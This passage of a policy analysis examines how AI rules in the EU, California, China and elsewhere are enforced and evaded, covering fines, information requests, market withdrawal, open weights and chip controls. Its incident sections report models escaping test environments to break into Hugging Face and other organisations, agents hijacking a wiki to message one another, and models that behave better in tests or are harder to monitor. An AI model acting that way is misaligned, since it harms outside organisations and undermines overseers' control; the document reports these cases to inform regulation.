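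There is also a bias in the other direction. Governments often legislate because a voluntary norm has failed. If the carmakers had reached 140 g/km in 2008, the EU might never have regulated them so strictly. Restraints that people keep willingly tend not to become laws, so existing laws deal with more stubborn problems than average. It is hard to say which bias is larger overall. For a proposal to stop the development of advanced AI, the first is probably the greater worry, because such a rule would be among the hardest to enforce.

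Famous cases are also a poor sample because people remember them when something notable happened. A fairer list would include binding rules that failed, such as the American controls on encryption. Those controls never went through a voluntary stage, so they don't appear in a comparison like this one.

Selection also happens within each case, because only some parts of a norm become law. In 1963, negotiators put into law the part of the moratorium that they could agree how to check, and left out underground tests. American legislators enacted the parts of the AI frameworks that companies already followed, but not the pause. A law may therefore outlast the norm it came from partly because its drafters left out the difficult part.

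Asking what made each restraint enforceable is therefore safer than counting successes. The car regulation covered a few large companies that had to register every product they sold in the EU, and officials could compare all of them on one number. The test ban covered explosions that other countries could detect from a distance. The Asilomar rules covered scientists who depended on a single main funder and wanted to publish.

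AI has some of these features. There are few frontier developers, and they sell their products openly, so a law about what they may release resembles the car regulation. But regulators lack an agreed measure and will have to watch for models that behave better in tests than in use. Restricting what developers train or use internally is more like restricting underground testing, which governments left legal in 1963 because they couldn't agree on how to inspect it.

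## What has happened where AI rules are already binding?

Outside China, binding rules for the developers of advanced AI are very new. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission couldn't fine providers of general-purpose AI models until 2 August. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Regulators have so far responded mostly by asking questions. Their experience is decent evidence on whether companies will answer a regulator, but much weaker evidence on whether they would obey an order to give up something valuable.

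### What the EU can demand

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI acting outside human control. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

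For the first year, the AI Office could ask for cooperation but couldn't compel it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office gained in August 2026, each stronger than the last. It can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model, bring in independent experts, and require access to the model and its source code. It can also order a provider to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

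A provider can offer commitments during this process, and the Commission can make them legally binding. This could matter for promises like the one Anthropic dropped in February. If a company offered to pause at a certain level of danger and the Commission made this binding, the company could no longer cancel the pause by revising its policy. No company seems to have made such an offer yet.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could owe more than €9 billion. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A startup that takes in €20 million a year could be fined three-quarters of that, so even a laggard with little revenue has some reason to comply.

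Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, but Article 101 of the Act appears to set the same 3% ceiling for those failures. If the lower figure were correct, a company might do better to refuse a request than to reveal a breach.

The Commission can use a second law against OpenAI, the Digital Services Act, which is the EU's online safety law. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act on 31 August 2026. Fines can reach 6% of turnover. But the law covers the service people use, including illegal content on it, and doesn't regulate how OpenAI trains its models.

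The AI Office has few people to do all this. Just before the new powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The New York Times later counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

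Besides using its own inspectors, the Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and another for companies that build on a model to complain about its provider.

### A year of duties without fines

Providers can show how they will meet their duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that signed, and Meta is the most prominent developer that didn't. A company that refused to sign the White House promises owed nothing under them, but Meta still has the same legal duties as its competitors. The Commission has also warned companies outside the code to expect more information requests and to provide more detail. (More than 180 organisations have signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, so that number is no measure of support for the rules on advanced models.)

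Between August 2025 and August 2026, these duties were law, but the Commission couldn't fine providers for ignoring them. That year is therefore a rough test of what a legal duty achieves without a penalty. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

Some providers that published no summary may have been within the law. EUbusiness explains that providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Publishing a summary can also be riskier than it looks, because copyright holders may use it in a lawsuit. Still, providers treated this duty, which nobody could enforce, much as companies treated the White House promise on bug bounties. Half the signatories seem to have neglected that promise, although it was fairly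 cheap to keep.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Later dates in the press are those of the announcements. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed the requests to Euractiv by 26 August and wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

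Most of those letters were about copyright rather than dangerous AI. According to Euractiv, the Commission sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered its informal questions. It sent safety questions to only some developers of the most advanced models because, Virkkunen said, it was already in close contact with others. She didn't name the recipients.

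The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. These topics overlap with the White House promises for which Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence. Companies had good reason to keep their defences out of public documents, but can describe them to a regulator in confidence.

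The letters were fairly mild. Mätzler reports that each was titled "Simple request for information", though he found the contents more complicated. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and Euractiv reports that the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

The Commission then toughened its language. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were not enough, according to a summary of that report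 in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

In November, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says it also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. Under a voluntary promise, a government that found a company's answers inadequate could only ask again, but the AI Office can fine a company that still won't answer.

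The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model by early December 2026. In November, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament were still urging EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests that officials had used none of these. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, has complained that enforcement falls short of what he would like.

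However, four months without a fine is weak evidence that the regulator is timid. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Even a regulator that intended to punish AI companies severely would probably have had a similar record by December. It would be more worrying if the AI Office had still not evaluated a model by late 2027.

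### A break-in that the rules nearly missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment with limited internet access. The models got onto the open internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large online repository of AI models and data, apparently looking for help with the test (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026; DW). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, and in September Google reported that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies.

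OpenAI's test environment was one of the partial forms of isolation that developers had kept. It failed because the models got out, not because OpenAI dropped it to make a better product. A law requiring the same environment would have failed in the same way, unless the law also led OpenAI to build a stronger one.

In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covered the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Commission holds that a provider's safety duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

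The Commission has a reasonable case. The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which the model enters another company's servers. According to Stan, the models also included Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. If customers could already use Sol, the exemption is harder to claim than for a model that had never left the company. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then (Soares, 2026, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

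Legislators wrote rules for products, but the harm came from a test. If the law doesn't cover what a company did, the company needn't break it, leave the country or lobby for repeal, which are the problems pessimists usually describe. The gap also has little to do with usefulness. Legislators could amend the definition without banning any product, though companies would probably resist rules that covered all their internal research.

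OpenAI's reporting under the Act has been uneven. Foo (2026) reports that, according to a Commission official, both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public. But OpenAI filed no formal report on a May incident in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

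In a third case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing roughly 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission wouldn't say when. The incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed it publicly only on 5 September (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*), so outsiders can't tell whether the company met the deadline. As late as the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said that companies decide how, when and what to report.

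### SB 53 and a law with a high threshold

As signed in 2025, California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

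The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

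A break-in that injured nobody doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the Hugging Face incident fell below the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his broader bill, SB 1047. A high threshold spares officials from reading about every minor fault, but they may also hear nothing about the near misses from which they could learn the most.

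California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating anyway. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models and adds that his department is monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. So a company can be investigated over an incident it had no duty to report. Bonta hasn't announced any penalty.

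An earlier dispute concerned the duty to follow a published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued the company had released this model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intention in the model's safety report (Fortune, 2026).

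OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but the case shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that the company wrote for itself. Under SB 53, describing safeguards more precisely makes a violation easier to prove, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep frameworks vague. Officials could counter this by setting a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) treats the level of detail as one of the main choices California faces in implementing the law.

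Supporters of SB 53 defend its approach as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, while officials check what they can. If the law's purpose is to collect evidence, the lack of fines is less serious than the fact that no reporting duty covered the Hugging Face incident, the most informative incident of the law's first year.

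The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes, so the fine alone can't explain why the largest developers have published their frameworks. More likely, they published because a framework costs little, most of them already had one, and none of them wants a public fight with the state's attorney general.

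### Other states and countries

New York and Illinois have similar laws, but New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect only in January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of the largest models. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

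China has gone further. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before publicly launching a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

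The Chinese regulator does remove AI products. In June 2025 it reported that the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 of them, including apps and agents, for offences such as operating without registration. The number suggests that many small operators ignored the registration rule and that the regulator was looking for them.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Known enforcement by early December 2026 |
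|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall | Requests to more than 30 companies, further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, no known fine |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No known fine; a separate investigation of OpenAI, with a subpoena |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | No fines during the first year, by policy |
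| China's registration rule | Removal of the service, among other penalties | More than 3,500 products dealt with by June 2025 in a wider campaign |

### Rules that take something away

Apart from China's registration rule, nearly everything in this record concerns disclosure. Suppose the probability that companies broadly comply with a disclosure law is 0.8 if every restriction on AI will eventually fall, and 0.9 if only restraints that a company can drop alone will fall. These numbers are illustrative, but they can't be far apart, because publishing a document is easy whichever view is right. Someone who began with even odds would then give the second view a probability of about 53%. Companies haven't complied perfectly with SB 53, and even if they had, that would barely change anyone's mind.

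Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways, certain kinds of social scoring, and the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or school, with narrow exceptions. OpenAI now lists several of these bans in its guidance to customers. This is some response to the law, but it requires little change from a company whose main products don't depend on the banned uses. Companies that sold software for reading employees' faces have the most to lose. If they had abandoned a profitable product, that would be much stronger evidence of the law's effect than OpenAI's guidance.

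The bans also leave close substitutes. An employer that can't use AI to detect boredom in a video call can still use the same model to summarise the call. If the usefulness of the restricted AI decides which rules survive, these bans should survive more easily than most. The Act's rules for other high-risk uses, such as some AI systems in hiring, would have cost more companies more money, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

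In an older case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately. It restored the service about four weeks later, after telling users more about how it used their data, giving them a way to object to the use of their data in training, and adding an age check. The authority was enforcing privacy law, and the block covered only one country for about a month. But OpenAI obeyed a costly order while ChatGPT was growing extremely fast.

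China's registration rule is stronger evidence, because it has lasted more than three years and makes companies wait before they can sell. Baidu introduced its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group of users in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, after receiving approval. Five months is a long delay when companies are competing for users. The leading Chinese developers accepted the rule and kept building competitive models.

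China's experience is hard to reconcile with the claim that every restriction on AI will fall, whatever its legal form, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen in California or Brussels. Chinese companies can't campaign openly against the rule, and a company that defied the regulator would risk far more than a fine. The rule also helps the government control political speech, so officials have a motive to enforce it that has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Complying has probably become easier since 2023, as officials have approved hundreds of services and companies have learned what officials want.

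No legal order required the largest sacrifice an American developer made in this period. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks, according to an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The company may have wanted to protect its reputation or show regulators that they didn't need to intervene. It could end the pause whenever it liked, whereas a company under a withdrawal order has to satisfy the official who issued it.

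The Commission's power to withdraw a model would test whether legal restrictions can hold under commercial pressure, but it may be too blunt for most incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could respond to such an order by saying it had shut down the model and was now using a different one. He wants regulators to specify what else they can require, and suggests this might include restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem. That would be a temporary form of AI isolation, imposed by an authority that could fine a company for ending it early. No regulator appears to have ordered this yet.

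## Can developers escape a national rule by moving or by choosing where to release?

A regulator can restrict only what happens in its own territory or what companies sell there. A developer that dislikes a rule might therefore move its offices, train its models in another country, or release a product everywhere except where the rule applies. Lawyers call this jurisdictional arbitrage. The usefulness argument relies partly on this, and partly on law-breaking and repeal.

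### Moving the company or the training

Companies threaten to leave more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters.

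A government may still claim authority over a company that has moved abroad. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, was founded in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would review whether the deal complied with Chinese export controls.

Moving only the training abroad can work better. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London for copying its photographs to train an image generator. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Stability is a London company, but British copyright law doesn't forbid copying on computers in another country.

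The EU tried to stop developers from avoiding its copyright rules by training models abroad. Under *Recital 106* of the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if the training happened elsewhere. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower standards abroad. But a recital explains a law and can't create a duty by itself. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* also points out that the passage explicitly mentions only the copyright policy, not the separate duty to publish a summary of the training data.

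### How far the EU AI Act reaches

*Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act applies the rules for general-purpose models to any provider that places one on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding but which it follows in enforcement, placing a model on the market includes selling access through an API, offering a chatbot on a website, and uploading the model to a public repository, even free of charge. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) gives the full list.

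Suppose a company in San Francisco trains a model in Texas with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. If it sells access to even one customer in Lyon, the EU's AI Act applies. The model would fall under the Act's strictest duties, because the EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could cause large-scale harm. The safety duties cover the model's whole life, including the training run in Texas. Article 54, in Mishcon de Reya's text of the Act, also requires the company to appoint a representative in the EU before selling there.

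If the company sells only to Americans, it is mostly outside the Act. But the Commission thinks that a model used only inside a company can still count as being on the EU market if that use is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU. An American startup might also build a travel app on the model and sell it in Spain. Freshfields says the model's developer then remains responsible for the model unless it has clearly excluded such use, which it can do in a contract. In that case the duties pass to the startup, even if it is a much smaller company.

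If a company in Hangzhou trains a model and uploads the weights for anyone to download, the same Article 2 applies, but the company's duties depend on how much computation the training used. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, and the model uses 37 billion parameters to process each one. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the product of these two numbers, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. A free and open model below the threshold is exempt from several duties, including the one to appoint a representative, though its developer still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. A model trained with ten times as much computation would not qualify for the exemption, even under an open licence.

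The Act treats the two companies alike on paper, but the American company has European customers and revenue to lose. A Chinese developer that gives its model away may earn nothing in Europe, so regulators may be unable to collect a fine, and the threat of one would then do little to deter it.

### What it costs to leave a market

A law that applies only to products sold in a country constrains a company only as much as the company wants to sell there. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and a new EU rule would reduce its earnings by 3% wherever it followed the rule. Following the rule worldwide would cost $1.5 billion, while following it only in the EU would cost $300 million plus the cost of making a separate EU version.

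If a European rule requires a shopping agent to ask before it spends money, a separate version for Europe might cost $10 million, so only Europeans would get the extra question. But if the rule governs how the company trains its model, a separate version would need a second training run. If that run cost $2 billion, following the rule everywhere would be cheapest, and customers in Brazil and Japan would get the European standard too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

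Leaving Europe would cost this company $10 billion, so neither rule would drive it out. A country that supplied only 1% of the company's earnings would have much less influence. The company would lose $500 million by leaving that country but $1.5 billion by changing how it trains its only model, so it would leave.

Even the EU's influence has a limit. If a rule about training cut a developer's worldwide earnings by more than 20%, the developer would earn more by leaving the European market. A rule that stopped it from training more capable models might easily cost that much. So a law tied to sales can make a developer accept quite expensive precautions, but probably can't make it stop training more capable models.

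### Products that came late to Europe

Companies have held back several AI products from the EU, and most of the well-known ones arrived in the end.

| Product | Released elsewhere | Released in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Just under four months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Almost 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Five months |
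| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under three months |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones | Announced June 2026 | No date as of July 2026 | Unknown |

Some developers changed their products before releasing them in Europe. Google gave users more information and more control over their data after Ireland's privacy regulator objected to its plans for Bard. Meta at first released only a text version of its assistant, and said it hadn't trained the underlying model on European users' data. The companies wanted European customers enough to make these changes, so the same commercial pressure that led developers to connect their systems to the internet helped regulators here.

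These delays are only indirect evidence about AI safety laws. The disputes over Bard and Meta's assistant concerned privacy, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025. Companies also stagger launches for non-legal reasons, such as translation, and may find it convenient to blame a regulator for the delay.

The Siri case shows how hard it can be to tell whether a law prevents a release or the company chooses to withhold it. On 8 June 2026, Apple blamed the delay of its new assistant in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give competitors equal access (*Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*). Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for bringing the assistant to Europe while safely supporting rival ones. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nothing in the law prevented Apple from launching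 it, and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). Apple describes the same 18 months as a gradual rollout of its solution. This was the second such delay for Apple's AI features (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). Apple's chief executive discussed it with the EU's technology commissioner on 30 June, but the assistant stayed blocked (Stanciuc, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, 2026).

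Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset. The Commission has applied the law's platform duties to the iPhone and iPad operating systems, but not to those of the Mac and Vision Pro, so Apple withheld the assistant exactly where the duties applied. The law stopped Apple from selling an assistant with privileged access to the iPhone, but the law had not yet led to one that competes on equal terms.

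Whether keeping a product off a market counts as escaping a rule depends on what the rule is for. A privacy law protects the people who use a product, so if nobody in Europe can use it, Europeans' data is safe from it. But if a law restricts models that help hackers, and a developer keeps such a model off the European market and sells it elsewhere, somebody on another continent can still use it to attack a hospital in Europe.

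### Italy's two blocks

Italy's block of ChatGPT is the clearest case of a single country making a developer change a product. The data protection authority issued its order on 30 March 2023. On 11 April it set out the conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after changing its privacy notices, user controls and age checks. OpenAI had no office in Italy and could have treated the country as too small to bother with, but the privacy law behind the order applied across the EU, and other national authorities had begun to ask questions.

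Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that the use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose significantly in Italy after the ban. So customers evaded the order while the company obeyed it. That kind of evasion does little harm to a rule meant to change a company's conduct.

OpenAI later reduced the number of regulators it had to deal with by moving into the EU. Under European privacy law, a company with a main office in one member state answers chiefly to that state's authority. In 2023 OpenAI had no such office, so Italy could act alone. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which put Ireland in charge of most new cases. The AI Act leaves less room for this, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU.

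The Italian authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek in January 2025, but the Chinese company responded differently, saying that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. Its app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before the order, shortly after the authority asked the company for information, so new users lost the easiest way to get it. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its models, so anybody in Italy with enough computing power could run one without dealing with the company. American cloud companies were offering the same models within days.

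### Weights that anyone can copy

Releasing a model's weights is the most complete way to escape a territorial rule, and a developer can escape this way without meaning to. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, which works if the model runs only on the provider's own computers. If thousands of people have copied it, the provider can delete only its own copy.

Developers have used licences to keep open models out of Europe, at least officially. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the versions that could process images. They could still use finished products that other companies had built on those versions. The licence did much more to protect Meta from legal risk than to protect Europeans from the model, since a European who found the files on another website could still run them, in breach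 of the licence.

The AI Act also has a gap for people who modify open models. According to Freshfields, the Commission normally treats them as new providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it may break other laws but probably doesn't take on a model developer's duties. Regulators would have to rely on the original developer to prevent such removal before release, while there is still someone they can give orders to.

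### Chips are harder to copy

The United States has used hardware controls to try to restrict what Chinese developers can train. Rules the Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. They also covered chips that factories abroad make with American technology, so a Chinese company couldn't avoid the rules by ordering the same chips from Taiwan.

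Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, quickly found a legal way around the rules. They applied to chips that exceeded certain limits, including one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore built the H800, a version of its leading H100 chip that exchanged data at less than half the speed, and sold it in China. The department closed this gap a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of H800s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them.

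Smuggling came next. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes mostly from news reports and court cases. Other chips reached Chinese companies without entering China. TBS News' *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* describes American guidance from June 2026 meant to stop Chinese AI companies from buying advanced chips through subsidiaries in other countries. The guidance applies to future purchases, so data centres that already have the chips can keep running. Experts also still worry about front companies.

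It is uncertain how much all this has held back Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. But nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese developers had less capital and started later, which would have put them behind anyway, and the shortage of chips gave them a strong reason to find more efficient methods. The controls probably made advanced training slower and more expensive in China, but they clearly didn't prevent it.

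### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls in the other direction, with a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and the other 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the revision is part of the commerce ministry's routine work and isn't aimed at any particular country.

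The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A customer in Jakarta could keep sending questions to a model in Shanghai, but a company that wanted to install the same model on servers in Jakarta might need a licence. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

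That exemption is sensible, because no licence can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded, as Britain discovered with its machine designs. But it makes the controls depend on officials acting before the first release, and it gives developers some reason to publish early. The government seems to have anticipated this problem. In July, the Trivium China Podcast discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, which could change how Chinese companies release model weights. The ministry has also required companies to register some transfers in advance since the day it published the draft list, without waiting for the final one, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

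China aims to keep valuable technology at home and prevent its misuse, which isn't the same as making AI safer for everybody. Still, if the final rules slow the release of open weights, they would partly block the easiest way to avoid other countries' laws.

### When each country can act alone

A company can look for a more permissive country only because national rules differ. A government may allow what its neighbours forbid because it thinks the danger is exaggerated or wants the investment. Governments can also run dangerous projects themselves. The AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

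Several governments want an international agreement for this reason. In September 2026, 20 countries issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly calling for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)). The EU renewed its campaign for a global pact after the American midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk, summarising a report in the Financial Times, writes that the EU hopes a weakened President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening to raise the subject with the new Congress, though not a quick one, and the EU is also pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

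The elections may help less than EU officials hope. The US president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them, so a Democratic Congress can't sign a pact that Trump doesn't want. It could pass a law with similar requirements, but he could veto it.

Canada has proposed something more modest, an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with other governments in September (The Canadian Press, 2026, in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said governments urgently needed to set up the board (Karadeglija, 2026, in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). Several European campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders to support it.

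The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board recommends standards for banks and other financial companies but can't force anyone to adopt them. Its members agree to put the standards into national law, and they review one another's progress. If Canada follows this model, the agreement between governments would be no more binding than the promises companies made in Seoul, but the resulting national laws could carry fines.

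A group of willing countries might also manage without the United States, at least for rules tied to sales. In the earlier example, the EU supplied 20% of a company's earnings, so the company would leave rather than accept a training rule that cost more than that. If countries supplying another 15% adopted the same rule, the limit would rise to 35%. Each new member makes leaving more expensive, and the arrangement can survive one country's refusal, unlike a treaty that needs every country to join. But the group would have no leverage over a government laboratory, or over a company whose backers don't care about selling abroad.

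### Which restrictions are hardest to escape?

| What the rule restricts | The main way out | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
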